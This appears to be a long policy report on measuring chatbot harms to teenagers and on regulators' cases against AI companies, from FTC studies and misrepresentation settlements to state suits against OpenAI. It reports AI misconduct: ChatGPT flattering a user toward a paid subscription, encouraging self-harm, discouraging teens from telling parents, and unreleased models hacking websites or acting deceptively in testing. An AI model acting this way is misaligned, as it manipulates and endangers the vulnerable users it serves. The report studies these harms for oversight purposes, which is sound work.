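Tests that find no harmful answers don't prove that a model never gives them. If investigators run 3,000 tests and see none, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

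It takes even more work to show that an update made the chatbot worse. Suppose the old version encourages self-harm in 0.1% of relevant conversations and the new one in 0.2%. In 1,000 conversations with each version, investigators would expect one harmful answer from the old version and two from the new one, a difference that could easily be luck. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed with each version is:

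*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when the versions do not differ. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.002995 and the divisor is 0.000001, which gives about 23,500 conversations per version, or 47,000 in total. Investigators would expect about 24 harmful answers from the old version and 47 from the new one.

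Testing a model by hand with 30,000 conversations, at 20 minutes each, would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time investigator. An agency would have to automate the work, using one model to write the user's messages and another to grade the answers, and it would need technologists to build and check the system.

When harmful answers are rare, most of the answers an automated grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose investigators run 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them (0.1%) contain a harmful answer. A grader that catches 95% of harmful answers flags 95 of these. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, it adds 999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. An agency that treated every flag as a violation would report about eleven times the true rate, and the company's experts would quickly notice the error.

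The remedy is for people to read the flagged conversations, which is manageable because there are 1,094 of them rather than 100,000. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms would be quicker, but a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the agency assumes the grader flags 1% of good conversations and it actually flags 1.1%, the agency's estimate of the harmful rate roughly doubles.

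Human graders do not always agree. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An agency should therefore write its grading rules before it sees the answers, have at least two people grade each flagged conversation separately, and report how often they disagreed.

### What recent tests found

Advocacy groups have run much smaller tests than these and found high failure rates. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had researchers pose as three 13-year-olds. One asked ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, another about eating disorders and the third about substance abuse. Each persona had 20 prepared prompts, according to *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025). PBS reports that the researchers also repeated their questions on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 responses dangerous.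 ChatGPT typically warned the user, then gave detailed, personalised advice anyway.

If all 1,200 responses came from those 60 prompts, the researchers sent each prompt about 20 times. Repeating prompts is a good way to measure how much the answers vary by chance, but it doesn't widen the range of things the supposed teenagers said. The result therefore depends heavily on which 60 prompts the group wrote.

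The group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in October 2026. According to Brinsa, it set up four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. It asked the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each question, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 32% to 50%. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group applies its method inconsistently across AI products.

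The largest of these tests is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which covers more than 4,000 prompts and comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The institute had run its prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, and it ran them again after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary, and it fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. It did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

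The institute's sample was large enough to support its main finding, since failures this frequent are easy to detect, but too small to rule out rare ones. If the institute ran about half of its prompts after the launch and never saw a particular harmful answer, that answer could still occur as often as about once in 700 prompts. The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

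OpenAI disputed the results with data that outsiders can't check. It told Fried that, on a larger scale, ChatGPT had shown crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the period of the tests. Even if that is true, it may not refute the institute's results, because more teenagers may have been in distress, or ChatGPT may have shown hotlines more often to teenagers who didn't need them.

The parental alerts caused a sharper dispute. ChatGPT is supposed to warn a linked parent when a teenager shows signs of serious risk. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that the alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. In the 2026 test, the system sent only two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced none. OpenAI replied that much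 of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

That may explain some of the institute's results, but not CCDH's. CCDH left its accounts linked for at least a day before it started testing. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents never did. Four accounts are too few to show how often alerts fail, but they are enough to justify asking OpenAI why two of them produced no alert.

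### Long conversations, memory and updates

Most tests use short conversations on new accounts, which may make a chatbot look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In the second stage of its 2026 test, CCDH continued each of the 71 conversations in which it had judged the chatbot's answer safe, for up to 20 more minutes. Brinsa reports that by the end, 98 of the 120 conversations had produced a harmful answer, which means that 49 of the 71 (69%) did so only after they were continued.

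The conversations differed in more than length. The researchers often told ChatGPT that the question was for homework, research or fiction, which may have mattered more than the extra time. To isolate the effect of length, investigators would have to send the same message after, say, two, 50 and 200 earlier messages on neutral subjects. They would also have to repeat each version thousands of times if the harmful answer was rare.

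A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is harder to reproduce, and it may affect the safeguards as well as the answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects, so it suspects that alerts depend on the account's history. To test this, an agency has to build up accounts for weeks. The company may also interrupt the test, as OpenAI did when it temporarily paused CCDH's Irish teen account. CCDH counted the unfinished conversations as safe, which if anything made ChatGPT look safer.

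Updates can make even a careful test out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Investigators who tested ChatGPT the week before or the week after would have missed the flattery. A company can also change the system prompt or a filter without announcing it.

ChatGPT for Teens shows how hard it can be to tell which version of a product an investigator tested. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features rather than a separate model. OpenAI introduced it gradually, so two teenagers could have had different protections on the same day. In July 2026, during or shortly before the institute's first round of tests, OpenAI also announced more frequent break reminders and wider parental alerts. That round's "before"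 results may therefore cover more than one version of the product.

An agency can reduce the problem by recording the date, account type and displayed model name for every conversation, and repeating a fixed set of prompts each week. A sudden shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but the agency would need the company's records to find out what the company changed and why.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

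In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders, which it uses for research, to seven companies that offer chatbots to consumers: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the study.

The questions concerned how the chatbots affect children and teenagers as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, what they do to reduce it, and how they enforce their own age limits. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they design and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from conversations. DLA Piper adds that the orders covered complaint handling and features meant to lengthen sessions. The answers should let the agency compare seven companies' safety testing, which no outside researcher can do.

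The FTC does not seem to have published a report, almost 15 months later. DLA Piper notes that such studies often take years, and one of social media and video streaming companies took almost four. A study of big technology companies' investments in AI developers was quicker, with a staff report about a year after the FTC sent those orders (FTC, 2025). But the chatbots have changed a great deal in the meantime, so a report based on the companies' first answers would partly describe products that no longer exist. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the month the chatbot orders went out and ChatGPT for Teens 11 months later, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

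The study also has limited use in a lawsuit. According to DLA Piper, the FTC does not use information from such a study for law enforcement, though the information can guide later investigations. If a company's answers suggest that it ignored its own test results, the agency would have to open an investigation and demand the evidence again.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened such an investigation in the summer of 2026, though apparently with a different focus. On October 14 it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency has confirmed this but said little more, and most of the details come from an unnamed person who spoke to Curi. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify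 about their products.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic. No later step in the investigation seems to be public.

The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. Those incidents are quite different from a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself. The request for documents on safeguards may cover such conversations, but that is unclear without the text of the demands. The marketing materials could matter more, because if a company advertised its models as safe while its staff were recording serious failures, the FTC would have some basis for a deception case.

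The FTC also intends to send demands for information to outside AI organisations, probably including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as under investigation, while *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists it among the organisations from which the agency plans to request information. Either way, an outside evaluator is a useful source because it may hold test results for models the public has never used, and messages showing when it told the company about a problem.

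However, companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily, often under confidentiality agreements. If they expect the FTC to collect whatever an evaluator finds, they may allow less testing or insist that the evaluator keep fewer records. METR's files may also contain little about self-harm, because its work concerns what models can do more than how chatbots treat vulnerable users.

### What company records can prove

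With access to conversation logs, an agency can count how often real users raised self-harm and how often the chatbot encouraged it, and check whether this became more common after an update. Outside tests can't measure these rates. The logs also show how teenagers write, so the agency doesn't have to guess, and they include long conversations and accounts with months of history that it would otherwise have to create.

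Logs can also show which part of a safeguard failed. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's alert system first looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parent. CCDH couldn't tell why its American and Canadian parents heard nothing. The software may have missed the conversations, a reviewer may have decided against an alert, or OpenAI may have sent one that never arrived. OpenAI's records should show which of these happened within hours. The cause matters legally because a policy of not alerting parents in such cases would be easier to challenge than a lost email.

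Internal test results and messages can prove what the company knew and when. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI volunteered that account, but an agency would normally have to demand documents to learn anything similar, because test conversations with the model can't reveal what happened inside the company. Messages between engineers may also show that somebody proposed a safeguard, what it would have cost and why managers rejected it. An agency needs that evidence to prove that leaving out the safeguard was unfair.

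The company's records have gaps too. Its tests cover only the problems its staff thought to look for. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process when it updated GPT-4o. Staff may also have discussed a problem by phone without leaving a written record. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, so an agency that opens an investigation should immediately order the company to preserve relevant records.

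The logs also contain some of the most private things people write. Because sensitive conversations are rare, an agency that samples at random has to search an enormous number of accounts. By OpenAI's figure, 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so an agency would need a week of records from about 20 million users to find 30,000 of them. In November 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over OpenAI's objection that this would invade users' privacy. But removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation, particularly when the user has described a family, a school and an illness.

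The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, may also make it harder for a government agency to obtain users' conversations with a chatbot. The Act restricts when certain online services can give the government the contents of customers' messages. It seems unsettled whether the Act protects chatbot conversations, and a company could use that uncertainty to resist or delay a demand for them.

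One way to protect users is to leave the logs on the company's computers. The agency would write the grading rules and choose the sample, and the company would run the grader and report the counts. Agency staff would read only a few hundred flagged conversations, with the names removed. They could check the company's honesty by looking for their own test conversations in the results. The agency would see far fewer people's conversations this way, but the company would have to build the system, and the two sides could argue for months over the grading rules.

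Delay is hard to avoid because a company can contest a demand for records while it keeps changing the product. An agency can save time by first asking for a few small sets of records, such as the list of model updates, safety test results and the minutes of meetings where the company approved each release. The agency could then work out which weeks of logs are worth pursuing if the company objects.

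## Proving that a company misdescribed its AI product

An agency's simplest case against an AI company is that the company described its product falsely. The agency compares the claim with the evidence for it and doesn't have to decide how the model ought to behave, because the company set that standard in its advertisement.

The agency can win by showing either that the claim is false, for example by testing the product, or that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim when it made it. The FTC has long held that an advertiser who states a fact about a product also implies having evidence for it, so a claim without evidence is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. The second approach suits AI products well because it leaves the expensive testing to the company. If the agency demands the test results and the company has none, the agency has proved most of its case.

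Agencies have more experience with cases about misdescribed AI products than with any other kind of AI case. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen that the FTC filed between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the total depends on which cases are included.

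### The FTC's record

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. The FTC didn't need to find a bad letter, because it alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check the chatbot's work.

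Workado sells a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and it advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, while customers submitted marketing copy. The model correctly identified non-academic AI-written text about 53% of the time. Workado had not built or trained the model, according to the FTC complaint.

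Investigators can prove a gap this wide with a small test. If they submit 20 AI-written texts, a detector with 98% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of making three or more mistakes, while one with 53% accuracy will almost certainly make at least three. Investigators could run that test in an afternoon, whereas measuring a rare harm in a chatbot can take tens of thousands of conversations.

The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other customers, had exaggerated how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Its complaint cited a 2022 incident in which a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. A single miss would disprove a claim that the scanners catch every weapon, but it is weak evidence against a claim that they catch most.

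The case against NGL Labs most closely resembles one over a safety claim about a chatbot. NGL ran an anonymous messaging app that it marketed as a "safe space for teens", and claimed that AI moderation filtered out bullying. Parents and teachers complained that students were receiving threats and sexually explicit messages, and outsiders who tested the app found such abuse rampant. NGL changed neither its marketing nor its AI, according to *FTC Introduces Novel Ban in Its Settlement with NGL Labs*. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney obtained a ban on offering the app to anyone under 18. But ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies, reports that they had also accused NGL of marketing unfairly to children and sending users fake messages. The false claim about AI alone might not have been enough for a ban.

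In 2026 the FTC settled three cases against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which used AI mainly as a sales pitch for an advertising service called Active Listening. The firms told local businesses that the service used AI to pick up people's conversations through smart devices and find likely customers, and that those people had opted in. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. The agency made the orders final in August (FTC, 2026).

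Air AI sold a "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer service staff. It also told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. Customers lost about $19 million. Growth Cave, which settled in January, promised "AI software" that would automate most of the work in a business scheme that cost consumers nearly $50 million, Everything-PR reports.

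| Company | Main terms of the order | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | No claim to perform like a lawyer or other professional without evidence; notice to past subscribers | $193,000 | FTC |
| Evolv | No unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or screening speed; certain schools could cancel their contracts within 60 days | None | Everything-PR |
| Workado | No accuracy claims without evidence; a description of the evidence on its website within a day of any claim | None | FTC |
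| NGL Labs | No users under 18 | $5 million | ICPEN |
| Air AI | No more selling of business opportunities | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 was to be paid | CFO Dive |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | No misrepresentations about their marketing services, voice data or geographic targeting | $930,000 | FTC |

All six companies settled, so no court has decided whether the FTC's evidence in these cases was good enough. The sums are also small. The FTC suspended most of the Air AI judgment because the company and its operators could not pay, and the $50,000 is about a quarter of a cent for each dollar that customers lost. Cox could pay, but DLA Piper notes that without a settlement the FTC could have sought refunds only through a slow process that begins with an administrative case.

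### Texas and the hallucination rate

Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies is more relevant to chatbots, because it concerned how often a language model writes false statements. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that reads patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it, according to the Texas Attorney General (2024). Pieces advertised that its rate of "severe hallucinations", which are serious false statements that a model presents as fact, was less than one per 100,000.

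Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number written as a percentage. The settlement defines hallucination broadly, as generative AI "creating an output that is incorrect or misleading", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hospital can't tell from that definition alone what makes an error severe or critical, or whether the company counts errors per summary or per sentence.

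Those choices can greatly change the rate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 summaries of 20 sentences each and find ten false sentences, all in different summaries. One of the ten could have led a doctor to give the wrong drug. The company could truthfully report either that one summary in 100 contains an error or that one sentence in 20,000 contains a severe error.

Pieces' own figures also varied. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate that Texas later investigated. There seems to be no public explanation for the difference. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly, or the company may have narrowed its definition of a severe error. Someone may also have confused a proportion with a percentage, because the 2023 announcement also gave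 the rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1%, not 0.001%. By September 2024 Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 5,400 summaries with a severe error, compared with about 54 at one in 100,000.

A company needs a lot of evidence to support such a low rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours of skilled work. Studies of AI summaries are usually far smaller. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes one in which reviewers checked the safety of 100 AI-drafted summaries in detail and found none that seemed likely to cause severe harm. With a sample of that size, the true rate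 could still be as high as about three in 100.

An agency could disprove the claim with much less work. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a review of 3,000 summaries would find about three severe errors. If the advertised rate were correct, the chance of finding two or more would be less than one in 2,000. It isn't clear whether Texas did a review like this. The attorney general said only that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told Fierce Healthcare that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that the advertised rate was false.

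The settlement's terms are more useful as a model. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its AI's output, it must either disclose the metric's meaning and method of calculation or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers what type of data and models it used for training, what the product is for, and which limitations and misuses could harm patients. Texas will monitor compliance periodically, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. Pieces paid no penalty, and it told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can rescind the agreement on request after one year.

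Texas set no maximum error rate. If Pieces measured one severe error in every 500 summaries and advertised that figure honestly, it would satisfy the disclosure terms. A hospital could then compare the figure with a competitor's or have staff check more of the summaries, but a patient would probably never see the figure.

### Italy and the missing warning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got into trouble in Italy for telling users too little, whereas Pieces got into trouble over a number it had published. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, objected that DeepSeek's chatbot did not adequately warn users that it sometimes invents facts. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, users saw only a generic notice, which was not in Italian, saying that they were dealing with an AI system and that its answers were "for reference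 only".

The authority closed the case in December 2025 without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. The company agreed to display a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to check the answers for inaccuracies. Another warning appears in the conversation when a user asks about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine or money. DeepSeek also agreed to put a warning on its registration page and translate its terms and conditions. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that these changes were part of the first country-specific version of DeepSeek's chatbot.

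GALA reports that DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these measures. If it failed to comply, the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had also closed cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI. Both agreed to similar warnings. NOVA AI must also make clear that it only gives users access to other companies' chatbots.

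The Italian authority did not need to measure how often DeepSeek's chatbot was wrong, because everyone agreed that it sometimes was. The FTC could bring a similar case because a company can deceive by omission, an idea that also underlies the agency's draft policy on AI accuracy. But the FTC might not gain much. A settlement like the Italian one would mostly require a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, and ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, has long displayed one.

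DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and letting it consult reputable sources. This commitment does concern the model's behaviour, but DeepSeek seems not to have promised a particular rate, and the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent hallucinations entirely. The authority can therefore check whether DeepSeek took these steps, but it has no agreed figure for judging whether they reduced hallucinations enough.

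### Holding companies to their promises

The same method can work for promises about how a chatbot treats its users. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models are supposed to behave. If a company advertises that its chatbot doesn't flatter users, but its own tests show that the chatbot often does, an agency can bring the same kind of case it would bring over a false accuracy figure. The FTC has treated privacy policies this way since the late 1990s, when it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of misstating how it used its members' personal information.

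A company would probably reply that its document describes goals rather than results. Fleischaker notes that statements about plans may carry less legal risk than claims about what a product does now. But even "we train our model not to flatter users" is a factual claim, and it is false if the company doesn't. The agency would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which is easier with an advertisement than with a 100-page document that few users have opened.

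A company can also be liable for false claims if it never deals with the public. The FTC accused Cox's two partners of supplying misleading sales material that Cox then used on its customers. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives app makers a false brochure about its model's safety could be liable when they repeat the claims to parents. The FTC has been more cautious about this theory since it withdrew an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, but a company can still be liable for supplying deceptive marketing material.

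The main weakness of the method is that a company can comply by claiming less. Workado can delete its accuracy figure and keep selling the same detector. The method may even discourage companies from publishing detailed test results, because the results give an agency more to check. Agencies can limit this effect by focusing on untested claims and not pursuing companies that made an honest error in a careful measurement.

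A truthful label also doesn't change the product. If a company warns that its homework chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, some students will switch to a better product or check what it tells them, but the rest will still get the same wrong answers.

The best reply is that many companies need to make specific claims to sell their products. A hospital is unlikely to buy software that summarises patients' records if the maker won't say how accurate it is. Pieces even guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract. Rangel expects buyers to rely more on accuracy figures as generative AI spreads. According to DLA Piper, seven of the FTC's last eight cases up to May 2026 concerned claims made to other businesses, which is consistent with business buyers demanding specific promises.

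This reply is convincing for hospitals and school districts, which can ask for evidence and write the answer into a contract. It is much less convincing for people who use a free chatbot. Teenagers don't ask for its failure rate before signing up, and adults who enjoy being flattered won't demand a chatbot that disagrees with them more. Companies can reassure these users with vague statements about safety, though several states now argue that OpenAI's assurances about ChatGPT were specific enough to be false. Legislators can partly solve the problem by making companies describe their safeguards. California's SB 243 already does this for crisis protocols, and the state could bring a deception case against a company that published a false description.

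A company can describe its product honestly and still break the law. In the Cox case, the FTC also said that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data from people's homes without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5.

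## Proving that a chatbot's conduct is unlawful

To prove that a company broke the law in how it released or ran its chatbot, an agency has to convince a court that the company should have acted differently and that its failure to do so hurt people. Agencies have been trying to prove this since early 2025, but none seems to have won a judgment yet.

### Snap's My AI and Character.AI

The FTC made the first attempt in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that My AI, a chatbot inside the app, posed risks to young users. The FTC had come across the problem while checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. The agency never published the complaint, so it isn't clear whether Snap was accused of deception, unfairness or both. Snap replied that the agency had not identified any tangible harm.

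The commissioners voted for the referral days before a new administration took office. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who did not take part in the vote, objected that the case misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became the FTC's chairman the following week. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued, and after almost two years it probably won't.

Utah sued Snap in state court in June 2025. Most of its case is about Snapchat's addictive features and the dangers of strangers on the app, but it also alleges that Snap gave teenagers its chatbot, My AI, without testing it properly. In one exchange the state cites, My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. No ruling on the My AI claims seems to be public.

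In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a companion chatbot company, Character Technologies. The state alleges that Character.AI's characters encouraged children to harm themselves and exposed them to sexual content, while the company presented the app as harmless entertainment. Kentucky's consumer law defines "unfair" as unconscionable, a stricter test than the federal one, so the state has to show something close to exploitation.

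Character Technologies' bankruptcy complicates Kentucky's case but may not end it. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets a state continue a case that enforces its consumer protection law. Kentucky could still win an order against the company's conduct, though it would have to wait with the other creditors for any money.

A private plaintiff got further than any of these agencies. Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old Florida boy who died after long conversations with a Character.AI character, sued the company in 2024. One of her claims relied on the Florida consumer statute that the state now uses against OpenAI. In its May 2025 *Order*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that one. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims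 about the ideas expressed in a conversation. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

### Florida's theories against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against OpenAI's companies, and nine of them also name the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Four are brought under the state's consumer statute and allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and misuse of children's data. The other six fall under other areas of law, such as negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state can win civil penalties only on the four consumer claims, and only if it proves that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

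The deception claim is the most conventional. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements that present the chatbot as helpful for health care without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It contrasts these with a study in which ordinary people using AI chatbots misdiagnosed medical cases as often as people working without one. Two users in the study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

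That study helps Florida prove deception but doesn't help it much to prove unfairness. If people do no better with a chatbot than without one, a promise of expert help looks false, but the chatbot hasn't made them worse off on average. OpenAI would surely also point out that the study tested older models than the one Altman was describing.

A second theory is that OpenAI secretly designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it. The complaint cites ChatGPT's use of "I", its tendency to avoid saying no, its suggestions for where the conversation could go next, and a memory feature that was on by default. OpenAI allegedly benefits because longer conversations produce more training data and more paid subscriptions. Garcia (2025) made a similar argument about companion chatbots to a Senate committee, describing memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

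Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. It told him that he was close to a historic discovery and would need the paid version to work it out, and he subscribed at once. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Unlike most injuries in the complaint, the subscription fee is a specific financial loss, and it is easy to connect to what ChatGPT wrote. But one user's logs can't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way. To prove that, the state needs internal documents, but the complaint relies mostly on press reports, published studies and other people's lawsuits.

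The third theory is that OpenAI released ChatGPT unfairly, without adequate testing or age checks. In 2024 OpenAI allegedly moved up the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety tests to one week, with Altman overruling staff who wanted more time. One employee complained that the company "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the launch was safe. Florida alleges that a child can use the free version without an account or register with a false date of birth, and that parents get no alerts unless the child's account is linked to theirs.

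Florida uses ChatGPT's wrong medical and tax advice only as evidence that the chatbot is unreliable, and does not claim that ChatGPT gives professional advice without a licence. One advantage of a licensing claim is that practising medicine without a licence can be illegal even if no one is injured. But states wrote their licensing laws for people who present themselves as professionals, and a company could reply that its chatbot only provides general information. A licensing claim therefore fits a chatbot that says it is a licensed therapist better than one that answers a question about a rash.

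The claim about children's data caused the first legal fight. Florida argues that OpenAI committed an unfair practice under state law by breaking the federal children's privacy law. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reports that Florida pointed to its many allegations unrelated to the privacy law. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). In September the judge sent the case back because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the state-law claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The dispute took up much of the summer,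 and in that time OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which changed some of the facts.

### The eight suits of October 2026

Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. Levy reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Iowa also alleges that the chatbot feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable users.

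Arizona presents its case as one about false safety claims (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*), but the suit also attacks how ChatGPT behaves. Levy reports that Arizona accuses the chatbot of encouraging teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. This is a more precise version of the dependence theory, and the state could test it by running conversations in which a supposed teenager mentions a worried parent, then counting how often ChatGPT advises against talking to that parent.

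Filing separately in their own courts gives the states eight chances of a favourable ruling, and the judges may apply different tests of unfairness. OpenAI also has to defend all the cases at once. But if one state loses, judges elsewhere could follow that ruling, and the states may duplicate a lot of expensive expert work unless they share it.

### Injury and cause in an unfairness claim

Florida's main unfairness claim lists ten practices, including offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing", for which the evidence is unusually specific. The state has pleaded the claim under both the federal test and an older test that some states still apply. Florida would prefer the older test because it does not expressly require the state to weigh benefits. OpenAI will presumably argue for the federal test, which some Florida courts have used.

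Death is a substantial injury under either test, even if it is rare. In 1984 the FTC ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not warning farmers effectively that its tractors could spray burning fuel. Serious accidents were very rare among the more than a million tractors, but they could kill, and a warning would have cost little by comparison. An agency can make the same argument about a chatbot that encourages self-harm, even if it does so rarely.

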